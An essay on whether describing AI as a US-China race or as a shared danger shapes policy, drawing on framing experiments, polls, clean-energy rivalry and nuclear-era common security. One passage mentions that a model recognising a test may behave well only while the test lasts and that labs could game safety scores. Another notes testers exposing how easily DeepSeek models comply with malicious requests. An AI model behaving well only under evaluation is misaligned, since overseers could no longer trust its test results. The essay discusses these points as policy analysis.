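The best-known experiments on metaphor are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city and asked what the city should do. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. About three quarters of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted social reform. In five experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that changing a single word could be enough to shift people's answers, and that the two metaphors produced a larger difference than the one between Democrats and Republicans. People didn't notice the influence and tended to explain their answers by pointing to the crime figures in the report.

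In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list of solutions instead of inventing their own. Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of metaphor in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments, added a group whose report contained no metaphor, and in two of the experiments also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. Readers came to favor enforcement more whichever version they saw, apparently just from reading about crime.

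Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since the first studies, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of opinion on each policy. They ran two more experiments with new measures, and describing crime as a beast again led people toward enforcement. The effect may well be real, but if it can vanish when researchers change the control group or the list of answers, it is a poor basis for predicting what a government will do. Thibodeau, Frantz and Berretta (2017), in *The earth is our home*, cite a review of many experiments that found metaphor about 6 per cent more persuasive than literal language on average.

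Much policy writing uses war and race as metaphors. *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) reports an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a fictional news article about cutting carbon emissions. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, the war version described the country's effort to "combat" excessive energy use, and the race version described its effort to "go after" it. A third version had no metaphor, and each version gave either a near or a distant deadline. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, and the deadline made no difference to the pattern. Each of the six groups had roughly 500 people, enough to detect quite small differences, so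 the result could be reliable without being large.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether talking about war would make people take AI seriously, or about the effect of describing a race with China. In the article, both the war and the race were against global warming, so every reader could be on the same side and no other country could win by getting there first.

A war against a problem can also turn into a war against people. When Ronald Reagan declared a war on drugs in the 1980s, the enemy came to include smugglers, dealers and users. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, conclude that such metaphors can do good or harm depending on the situation, and that blanket verdicts on them are misguided. The metaphor also hides parts of a problem. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* notes that describing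 COVID-19 as a war conveys the urgency but leaves out social distancing, the recovery phase and the need to find the source. A "war on unsafe AI" might encourage American and Chinese engineers to work together, or it might come to mean a war on Chinese laboratories.

### When the other side has to lose

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim studied rivalry between countries directly in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017). They described trade policies to a broad sample of Americans and varied whether the United States or its trading partner would gain or lose. Respondents cared more about gains to Americans than about total gains. Those who saw relations between countries as highly competitive even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

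Mutz and Kim found that people who already saw a contest wanted the other side to lose, and preferred a victory to an agreement from which everyone gained. If these people thought about AI the same way, an argument that a treaty would benefit both countries might reduce their support for the treaty. But Mutz and Kim varied who gained, not how competitive the relationship sounded, so their results don't show whether politicians can create that attitude by talking about a contest.

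In a study of how American support for free trade with China unravelled between 2001 and 2022, Leung argues that some firms lobbied against trade by describing it in terms of harmful foreign actions, which gave legislators a way to limit the backlash from voters. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* reports a survey experiment in which Democrats and Republicans who were reminded of a threat from China shifted their foreign policy preferences in parallel, whoever delivered the message. The two parties' supporters disliked each other as much as before.

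Threat messages also affect people in China. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised experiment in which Chinese internet users became more willing to share their data with private companies after reading a reminder of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The increase came mainly from men and university graduates, and nationalism is the probable reason. The finding gives some support to the worry that American talk of an AI race strengthens China's AI industry. Cheng (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, in which messages about a technological threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Neither experiment measured support for racing to build superintelligence, which is very different from willingness to share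 data.

### Wording about AI itself

Searches turn up very few experiments that describe AI as a race to some people and as a shared danger to others, then measure support for rules, treaties or spending. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most direct one in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three versions of a news article. In the first, a security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second included a warning that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and a quotation from Elon Musk. The third repeated the warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

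Respondents then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Zhang and Dafoe report that the article with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The article about staying ahead and the appeal to common humanity had little effect.

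Both of the last two articles contained the same warning about war, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to danger and ignore appeals to humanity. Zhang and Dafoe tested three articles on two questions, and with six comparisons, one may look significant by chance. The people who read no article had also been told that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how Americans would answer if nobody had mentioned a race. Perhaps the more useful result is that respondents on average weakly agreed with both policies, and a person's answer to one question barely predicted their answer to the other. Only readers of the Musk article tended to treat the two policies as alternatives.

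More recent experiments mostly vary which danger people read about and don't mention a rival country. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners who want the public to demand a treaty may therefore do better by warning about more immediate dangers. But those dangers give governments less reason to negotiate with a rival, because each country can deal with job losses by itself, unlike an escaped superintelligence.

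Critics of the shared-risk frame, such as AlgorithmWatch, worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings were still highly concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about people's concerns shortly after reading, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about where governments and charitable funders put their money.

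Messages about AI's benefits can change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of 2,142 Americans about ways AI might help the environment. Those people became less favourable to regulation and more favourable to government subsidies for adopting AI. Messages about an AI race often stress benefits too, so they might have a similar effect, but the study did not test them. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) did not test them either. It describes three survey experiments with 7,867 Americans, in which all the messages concerned what AI is and how it can be biased.

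At least two small experiments have asked people to imagine a US-China crisis over AI. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online group interested in AI risk estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in four ways. About half first imagined being a president who hears that China has made a breakthrough in AI. Imagining the crisis may have raised their estimates, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The other experiment, on 40 people in the United States, used a scenario in which a president must decide whether to order a pre-emptive strike on China after such a breakthrough. The scenario did not significantly change attitudes to international cooperation on AI, which were already favourable.

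### Polls that offer a choice

Polls show how much an answer depends on the question, though they can't show that wording changes minds. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 2,000 Americans that year, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37 per cent gave it a ten. RAND took this as a resounding endorsement of the view that the country must win. A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. The two sets of figures are quite similar, but Pew's wording makes it easier to see that many people care only moderately.

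Neither organisation asked what people would give up for that leadership. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that his firm, Change Research, put this trade-off to 2,702 American voters. Most preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. In an earlier poll by the same firm, a majority had also supported keeping the lead and slowing China down. A politician could therefore quote accurate polls for either frame, depending on whether the question mentions the lead alone or sets it against safety. Similar preferences appear outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment from December 2025 in which people compared policies with randomly varied features. They favoured safety over innovation and international over national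 rules.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. This suggests the worry comes from what people already think of China. If so, telling voters more about AI may do little to reduce hostility.

### From volunteers to officials

Different groups can respond very differently to the same wording. In 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year later only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Results from either group may therefore not hold for the people who decide on chip exports or safety tests.

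There are good reasons to expect officials to be less suggestible than participants in an experiment. They know more about the subject, so a single word is a smaller part of the information they use to decide. A participant who chooses "race" in a survey also faces no consequences for that choice. And officials must defend their decisions to colleagues who have read other memos, whereas most participants see one message that no one contradicts. Even a little contradiction can matter. When researchers showed Americans several arguments for action on climate change, including one about national security, alongside a message denying the problem, the arguments had little or no effect on people's beliefs.

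The gap may still be smaller than it seems. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results, one from political elites and one from the public, and found that scholars had overstated the differences. The name of Liberman's game also affected pilots as well as students, though a junior pilot playing for small stakes is not in a minister's position. Unlike either group, officials often choose the words themselves. An official who has described AI as a race for years may be hard to sway with a new phrase, and may use the old one mainly because it wins budgets.

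The best evidence on working politicians comes from Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators in late 2021, and randomly varied whether each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. They also varied whether the email stressed technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Compared with the background emails, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. Emails that stressed competition did no better than those that stressed ethics.

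That counts against the idea that legislators pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions China. But Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on links and attendance at an online seminar, which show interest but not how anyone would vote. The percentages are also relative to the background emails, so we can't tell from them how many legislators responded. And a wrongful arrest is not a danger that threatens rival countries alike.

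A better test would ask officials to make a decision, such as whether to place a six-month hold on a model that its makers can't fully explain. Researchers could give serving or recently retired officials, legislative staff and military officers the same technical facts, and vary only whether the briefing describes a contest with China, a danger to both countries, or neither. Before the decision, they could ask participants how bad a Chinese lead would be, how much danger haste adds, and what China is likely to do. In the race model, a frame could change the choice by changing these beliefs, and the answers would show which ones had changed. To see whether the effect lasted, researchers could give a second briefing that argued the opposite case and repeat the questions a month later.

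The study would need many more people than such studies usually recruit. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who approve the delay, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. About 35 per group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the Community Game. American state legislators are numerous enough for the larger study, and many of them vote on AI bills, so researchers could send them the different briefings before a real vote and compare how they voted. Testing whether American wording changes Chinese decisions would be much harder, since few Chinese officials are likely to join a study run from abroad. Retired officials or policy advisers might be the closest substitute.

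## Clean energy: a shared risk recast as rivalry with China

Until someone runs such a study on officials, climate policy is the nearest thing to a test. Like a loss of control over AI, climate change harms every country and has no enemy behind it. For more than fifteen years, American politicians have argued for clean energy partly as a way to beat China, so we can see what they did about a shared danger once they also described it as a contest.

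### A joint laboratory and a "Sputnik moment"

In November 2009 Barack Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, founded the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, where scientists from both countries would work on efficient buildings, clean vehicles and ways to capture carbon from coal. The two countries committed $150 million over five years, split evenly. Obama's energy secretary, Steven Chu, signed for the United States. In *The Race is On for Clean Energy Jobs*, Chu (2009) praised the partnership, then warned that China was moving quickly and that Americans would fall behind unless they acted boldly. He wanted Americans to work with China where they could and Congress to pass a climate bill. He evidently saw no conflict between the partnership and the race, since he offered both as reasons for the same policy.

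The Senate gave up on the climate bill in July 2010. That November, in a speech titled *Is the Energy Race our new "Sputnik" Moment?* (2010), Chu compared Chinese progress in energy with the satellite that had frightened Americans in 1957. He cited China's power lines, high-speed trains, a supercomputer and the thirty nuclear reactors it was building, out of about fifty under construction worldwide. He asked for more money for research, on which the federal government was spending $5.1 billion a year, or 0.14 per cent of its budget. In thirty slides he mentioned climate change once, in a quotation listing the benefits of new energy technology. Near the end he said that Americans had "much to gain by cooperating with China, India and other countries".

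Suntech, one of Chu's own examples, fits the Sputnik comparison badly. The company was then the world's third-largest maker of solar panels, and its founder had trained in Australia. It bought its raw silicon from American suppliers and was building assembly plants in the United States. Unlike the Soviet satellite, cheaper Chinese panels benefited Americans by cutting the cost of their solar power and bringing orders to American silicon makers.

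The Department of Energy's press release on the speech, *China's Clean Energy Successes Represent a New "Sputnik Moment" for America*, put China's share of the world's solar manufacturing at 40 per cent. American panel makers complained that much of this share was due to subsidies. In the International Trade Administration's *Final Determinations in the Antidumping Duty and Countervailing Duty Investigations* (2012), officials agreed that Chinese companies had been subsidised, at a rate of about 15 per cent. They also found that the companies had sold solar cells too cheaply in the United States, and estimated that a fair price would have been 18 to 250 per cent higher. The United States imposed duties, and China retaliated against American silicon. The American silicon industry, which had been a leading supplier to the world's solar factories, was the first industry hurt by the trade war.

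Even so, the two governments made their most important climate agreement two years later. In Beijing in November 2014, Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's new president, Xi Jinping, promised that his country's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) presents climate change as a shared risk, calling it "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". According to a White House fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, China had never before agreed to a peak, and the two countries also extended their joint research centre to 2020. Together they produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases, and their agreement helped bring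 about the Paris Agreement a year later, in which nearly every country set its own target.

Andrew Steer, who ran the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, welcomed the 2014 US-China climate deal under a headline calling for a race to the top between the two countries (*WRI Response to US-China Climate Announcement*, 2014). Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Donald Trump later took the United States out of the Paris Agreement, Joe Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump left it again.

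### Pressure or partnership

By then some strategists thought cooperation had been a mistake. In *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, Erickson and Collins (2021) began their argument with China's coal use. China burned more than four billion tonnes a year, half the world's total, and in 2020 its coal power capacity grew by about 30 gigawatts while the rest of the world's shrank by 17. Almost 200 gigawatts more were under construction or awaiting permits, enough to power Germany. Because coal plants often run for forty years, Erickson and Collins had little trust in Xi's pledge to make the country carbon neutral by 2060.

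Erickson and Collins worried mainly that China would use climate cooperation as leverage. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to keep climate change separate from other disputes, but a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that climate cooperation was closely linked with relations as a whole. By threatening to withhold cooperation, China could seek concessions on human rights or the South China Sea, and Erickson and Collins thought it would offer in return only climate promises that it would fail to keep. They wanted the industrial democracies to tax goods according to the carbon emitted in making them. Chinese goods made with coal power would then sell less well, and China would have to cut its emissions to win its customers back.

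In July 2021, almost fifty American groups, including the Sunrise Movement and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked Biden and Congress to cooperate with China on climate instead. In their open letter (Friends of the Earth, 2021), they blamed a "growing Cold War mentality" for endangering that cooperation, and they thought hostile talk about China encouraged racism at home and higher military spending. They pointed out that the United States had caused a quarter of all emissions since the Industrial Revolution and China half as much, and that American politicians had used China as an excuse to stay out of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, and to weaken the Paris Agreement. The groups also thought the two countries could naturally divide the work, since the United States led in research and finance and China in manufacturing.

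The two sides disagreed mainly about why China acts. The signatories gave no evidence that friendlier American language would close any Chinese coal plants. Erickson and Collins had better evidence about coal, but they underrated how far China was already moving for its own reasons. Chu had shown his audience a 2009 speech in which the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, promised to develop a low-carbon economy to gain an "advantageous position in the international industrial competition". That goal did not depend on American friendship or pressure. The 2014 agreement is also awkward for both sides, because the American and Chinese governments reached it during a trade war over solar panels.

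Colgan and Miller (2022) argued in *The rewards of rivalry* that the rivalry itself could be useful. A contributor to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?* suggested that a race to the top in clean energy and climate finance might be "just what the planet needs".

### Subsidies, tariffs and cuts

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 came closest to that idea. It put $369 billion into energy and climate, mostly through tax credits for companies that built clean power or made the equipment in the United States, and for people who bought electric cars. Biden (2022), in *Remarks by President Biden at Signing of H.R. 5376*, called it the biggest step forward on climate ever.

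When Biden introduced the Inflation Reduction Act in July 2022, in his *Remarks on Legislation To Combat Inflation, Promote Clean Energy Production* (2022), he argued for it on the grounds of household bills, jobs and the climate. He talked about competing with China only when he turned to a separate bill on computer chips. His trade representative, Katherine Tai, did combine the two ideas in her *Statement from Ambassador Katherine Tai Following Congressional Passage of Inflation Reduction Act* (2022), where she expected the law both to combat climate change and to help the country keep its competitive edge. A year after the signing, Biden said more about the rivalry. In his *Remarks on the First Anniversary of the Inflation Reduction Act* (2023), he spoke of the "existential threat" of the climate crisis and then complained that China had dominated clean energy supply chains for years while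 American factories moved abroad. He also recalled that no Republican had voted for the law. Any Democratic hope that competition with China would win Republican votes had therefore failed.

The two aims came into conflict in May 2024, when Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, according to the memorandum in the American Presidency Project's archive. He also raised the tariff on solar cells from 25 to 50 per cent, and increased those on batteries, magnets and graphite. The White House's *President Biden Takes Action to Protect American Workers and Businesses* (2024) justified the increases as a response to China's unfair practices on technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese companies could sell an electric car for as little as $12,000 and that Chinese officials thought their low prices would help the world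 go green.

CBS News (2024) quotes a Biden official's reply that cheap Chinese cars that hurt American businesses or workers "do not further the cause of EVs in this country". This is reasonable politics, because voters may turn against a transition that closes car factories, but it is weak climate policy. If a driver would have bought a $12,000 Chinese electric car but keeps an old petrol car because the cheapest American electric car costs far more, that driver goes on burning petrol. Few Chinese electric cars were on sale in the United States at the time, so the tariff mostly kept out cars that Americans might have bought later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) accepted that both countries had good reasons to support their industries but warned that a growing trade war could slow the clean energy transition.

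Trump then cut the subsidies. The law he signed on 4 July 2025 ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and those for household solar panels, heat pumps and insulation at the end of the year, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. To qualify for credits, developers of new wind and solar farms had to start building before 5 July 2026 or have the project running before 2028, according to EY's *Final reconciliation legislation modifies some IRA energy credits, repeals others* (2025). The first deadline has passed, so a company that breaks ground today has little more than a year to finish. The United States also formally left the Paris Agreement again in January 2026.

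Congress kept the focus on rivalry with China, however. Mondaq's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* calls the new limits on "foreign entities of concern", a category that covers many Chinese companies, a major change to the remaining credits. A&O Shearman's *Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Inflation Reduction Act* explains that a project loses its credit if too much of its cost goes on materials from such companies. In *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy expect the cuts to slow the growth of renewable power. They note that Congress aimed the cuts mainly at measures against climate risk, while its changes to the credit for capturing carbon suit Trump's goals of competing globally and penalising unfriendly countries. One of those changes could increase oil production, because companies can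 inject captured carbon dioxide into old wells to force out more oil.

The China argument did not protect climate policy from a change of government, as some people had hoped it would. Politicians who care about beating China but not about the climate can drop the solar farms and keep the restrictions. A purely environmental argument would probably not have saved the credits either, since Trump had campaigned against them.

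### What open trade in solar panels saved

Between 2010 and 2020 the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 85 per cent. China's share of world panel production rose from 1 per cent in 2001 to 78 per cent in 2021. In *Biden Administration Action to Increase Section 301 China Tariffs*, the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, later put China's share above 80 per cent at every stage of manufacturing.

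Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, estimated the value of the trade in solar panels. Panels get cheaper as manufacturers and installers gain experience, and the learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time total capacity doubles. After allowing for the price of silicon, Helveston and colleagues found learning rates of 20 per cent in Germany, 26 per cent in the United States and 33 per cent in China. They then considered a scenario in which each country, starting in 2006 (2007 in China), gradually shut itself off over ten years until it learned only from panels installed within its own borders. Prices fall more slowly in this scenario because one country's capacity doubles fewer times than the world's.

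| Country | Panel price in 2020, per kilowatt | Price if it had relied on itself | Savings from global supply, 2008–2020 | Extra cost in 2030 if it turns inward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $424 | $877 | $24 billion | 22–30% |
| Germany | $357 | $652 | $7 billion | 19–25% |
| China | $250 | $387 | $36 billion | 19–25% |

The three countries together saved about $67 billion (range $50–84 billion). All three gained, China the most, which suggests that trade can benefit more than one side.

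These model results depend on some strong assumptions. Helveston and colleagues kept the number of panels the same in both histories, although people would surely have bought fewer at double the price. Their estimate therefore counts the money saved but leaves out the solar farms that would not have been built. They also couldn't separate the effects of experience from those of subsidies, so Chinese taxpayers may have paid for part of the saving. Their hypothetical scenario is harsher than a tariff, since it also cuts off foreign research and investment. Panels make up only 20 to 40 per cent of the cost of most solar installations, so a panel price 25 per cent higher would add 5 to 10 per cent to the total. Nationalist policy would make solar power more expensive, but it would still be far cheaper than in 2010.

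Open trade had drawbacks that the model does not include. Cheap Chinese panels may have driven out other designs, such as thin-film cells, a market in which American companies had a sizeable share. Much of the world's solar silicon comes from Xinjiang, where investigators have reported forced labour. Helveston and colleagues mention both problems. They also note that installing solar systems employs ten times as many people as manufacturing them, so a tariff that protects factories can reduce total employment.

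### What voters made of the argument

Pollsters mostly found that talking about China increased support for clean energy. In a 2021 poll, the Asia Society's *Understanding American Voter Attitudes Toward U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* found that voters of all kinds supported clean energy more when the aim was to overtake China as the leader in the technology. Third Way, a centrist group close to the Democrats, commissioned two polls, each of 800 likely voters. The first, *America's Will to Win*, concluded that voters were sick of defeatism about China and would rally behind American clean energy. In the second, *How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*, voters were again more willing to invest in clean energy when told it would make the country more competitive. But the same poll found that they trusted Republicans more to handle China, which put Democrats who made the argument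 at a disadvantage. Third Way was looking for messages that would help Democrats, and it published the results as talking points.

Park (2024), in a workshop paper, tested the idea more strictly by giving different groups different arguments for protectionist climate policies, which favour American producers. Neither the economic nor the national security argument raised overall support, and support fell among the people who worried most about the environment. Perhaps they disliked paying more for the same solar panels, or suspected that the climate had become an excuse for protectionism.

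The results are compatible, because people can like the idea of beating China at clean energy and still not want tariffs on cheap solar panels. Lack of public support was not the main obstacle. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) cited a poll in which 69 per cent of registered voters already wanted the economy to move from fossil fuels to clean energy by 2050, and said that leaders had largely failed to respond. They also listed international competitiveness among the subjects researchers still knew too little about. Voters in the Asia Society's poll wanted the two countries to cooperate on climate change more than on anything except nuclear disarmament, and most wanted the United States to act even if China did no more. As with AI, people supported both competition and cooperation when they did not have to choose between them.

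### When a race reduces the danger

Solar power is the strongest example of a rivalry that served a shared goal, because the product the rivals raced to make reduces the danger. A solar panel replaces coal or gas no matter who made it or why, so the panels cut emissions even though Wen wanted exports and Chu wanted jobs. The United States lost most of its panel factories, but American builders could still buy the panels. A race like this helps everyone if the prize makes the world safer, if hurrying to win it adds little danger, and if the losers can use it too, which tariffs make harder.

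Some of the technologies on Chu's list meet the first condition less well. He admired a coal plant in Shanghai whose operators claimed an efficiency of 45 to 48 per cent, when the best American plants managed about 40. At that efficiency, a plant burns 11 to 17 per cent less coal for the same electricity. Emissions fall if it replaces an old plant, but they may rise if its efficiency leads a government to keep building coal plants that will run for forty years.

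A race to build the most capable AI meets the conditions only if haste adds little danger. People who believe engineers can control whatever they build may reasonably compare AI to solar panels, with new medicines as the benefit instead of clean power, while people who expect engineers to lose control if they hurry will compare it to coal plants or something worse. The example of clean energy can't settle this disagreement, because rushing to make solar panels leads at worst to panels that break.

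### Could rivals race for safety?

In principle the United States and China could compete to develop the best methods of testing and controlling AI, and the results would protect both. A country that loses the solar race loses jobs, but one that comes second in safety research can adopt its rival's methods and be better off. Governments might not want to share methods that have military uses, however, because better control would also make a rival's AI weapons more dependable.

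The solar race worked because buyers could easily compare panels by price and output. Nobody can yet measure how safe a model is, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Laboratories that competed on safety scores might therefore raise their scores without making their models safer.

Solar power also needed buyers before it was cheap. Germany's government guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity, and the installations this paid for helped make solar power cheaper for everyone. Buyers of AI mostly pay for what a model can do, so a race for safety probably needs a government to create the demand. A law like the one Amodei proposed, which would let officials block a model that failed independent tests, would create that demand because every company would need good methods of control to sell its models.

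Publishing a safety method does not take customers from a reckless AI company the way cheap solar panels take them from a coal plant. The carbon tax that Erickson and Collins proposed suggests a remedy. A group of countries could bar companies from selling or hosting models that had not passed certain tests, so that unsafe AI would lose money as dirty steel would under the tax. The countries' combined market would have to be large enough for companies to care about, and the ban would not stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model internally.

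Even a successful race for AI safety would protect people less than a successful race for solar power. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so every tonne that one country avoids helps, even if another country does nothing. With loss of control of AI, one careless developer might be enough to cause the disaster, whatever precautions the others took. A race for safety therefore has to raise standards at the worst laboratory as well as the best. The safety methods would have to be cheap and freely available, and each government would have to want its rival to use them.

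The history of the tax credits also suggests that officials who fund safety research because it will help beat China may cut it when it seems to slow their own country down, while keeping the chip controls.

A rivalry in finding faults in each other's AI models might be better for safety than a race. American government testers have already published how easily people can get DeepSeek's models to comply with malicious requests. They had a motive to look hard for faults, which a company's own testers may lack, and DeepSeek could read the results and fix its models. Chinese testers could do the same to American models. Each government would be trying to embarrass the other and might keep the worst flaws secret for its hackers to use, but users in both countries would benefit whenever either side published a fault.

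## Common security: from nuclear arms to AI

Common security is the doctrine that adversaries who can destroy each other can be safe only together. Politicians from both sides of the Cold War developed it for nuclear weapons in 1982, and several recent proposals for AI rest on similar reasoning. It is more ambitious than the United States and China looking for faults in each other's AI models, which they could do without agreeing on anything.

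### Safety with the enemy

Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden, set up the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues in 1980. Its members included Cyrus Vance, who had just resigned as American secretary of state; Georgi Arbatov, a member of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada; and Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat who had helped negotiate his country's treaties with the Soviet bloc. Others came from Poland, Britain and Norway, and from countries outside both blocs such as Nigeria, India and Mexico. The commission adopted its report, *Common Security*, on 25 April 1982, according to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

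The Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983), the French version of its report that the United Nations circulated, argues that nobody had an effective defence against nuclear missiles or was likely to get one soon. A country that added to its arsenal therefore remained just as easy to destroy. The result was a security dilemma, in which a side that came to think war was inevitable might strike first. Countries were spending about $650 billion a year on their armed forces, more than a twentieth of world income, and the commission saw little sign that anyone felt safer for it.

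They concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war or keep one limited, and that no country could make itself safe at another's expense. They did not expect capitalists and communists to settle their differences, but they wanted enemies to recognize that they shared at least one interest, survival, and to cooperate on it.

The Olof Palme International Center's *Common Security 2022* (2022) lists the commission's six principles. Every nation has a legitimate right to security, and military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes. Governments should show restraint, stop seeking security through military superiority, reduce their weapons and limit improvements to them, and avoid linking arms talks to other political events. The commission saw these talks as a way to survive, not as a reward for an adversary's good behaviour. Chinese officials took the opposite approach to climate change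 when they tied cooperation to relations as a whole.

Most of the concrete proposals concerned Europe. The commission wanted NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to cut their forces in central Europe to 900,000 troops each. It also wanted to clear battlefield nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range rockets, from a zone there. These stood so near the front that an enemy might overrun them early in a war, which would put local commanders under pressure to fire them first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* reported that the commission also recommended removing all chemical weapons from Europe. It wanted the two superpowers to cut their long-range arsenals and keep the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

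The commission thought that insisting on infallible verification would only prevent an agreement. Inspectors needed a good enough chance of catching violations to make cheating seem not worth the risk, and a government that gained from the treaty would have less reason to cheat anyway. Mobile launchers and missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads were harder to check than other weapons. The commission preferred to rely on satellites, adding automatic sensors or visiting inspectors where satellites were not enough.

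### Who ended the missile race?

The International Trade Union Confederation, a sponsor of the 2022 report, says in *Common Security 2022* (2022) that the original report "helped inspire" Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to negotiate an end to the Cold War. *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) traces a plausible route by which it could have done so, through people who knew each other. West European Social Democrats and peace researchers were discussing common security before the commission met. Bahr, its leading promoter in Germany, held that a country could find reliable security only with an opponent, never against one. Soviet scientists and analysts at Arbatov's institute met Western specialists regularly and took the idea home.

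For several years nothing came of this, because Leonid Brezhnev's government wasn't interested. When Gorbachev took office in 1985, he wanted reform but had no settled views on foreign policy, and he was willing to listen to the people who had been talking to the West. By early 1986, less than four years after the commission's report, he was speaking of common security himself. The idea took about ten years to gain acceptance in West Germany, where it had to go through party and public debate.

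In a radio address on 17 April 1982, eight days before the Palme Commission adopted its report, Reagan said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He and Gorbachev used the same words in their joint declaration in Geneva in November 1985. Hans Dahlgren, who had worked for the commission, recalls them speaking in a way that was "almost verbatim with the Palme Commission". The declaration is the best-known echo of the commission, but Reagan's earlier address makes it weaker evidence of the commission's influence than it looks.

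The treaty that the two leaders signed in December 1987 matters more. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and let each other's inspectors watch. Those who credit Western pressure point out that Gorbachev accepted the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981. The Soviet Union had refused it then, and NATO had begun to deploy new missiles in Europe in 1983. In their view, Moscow had to give way because its economy was failing and American military spending was rising.

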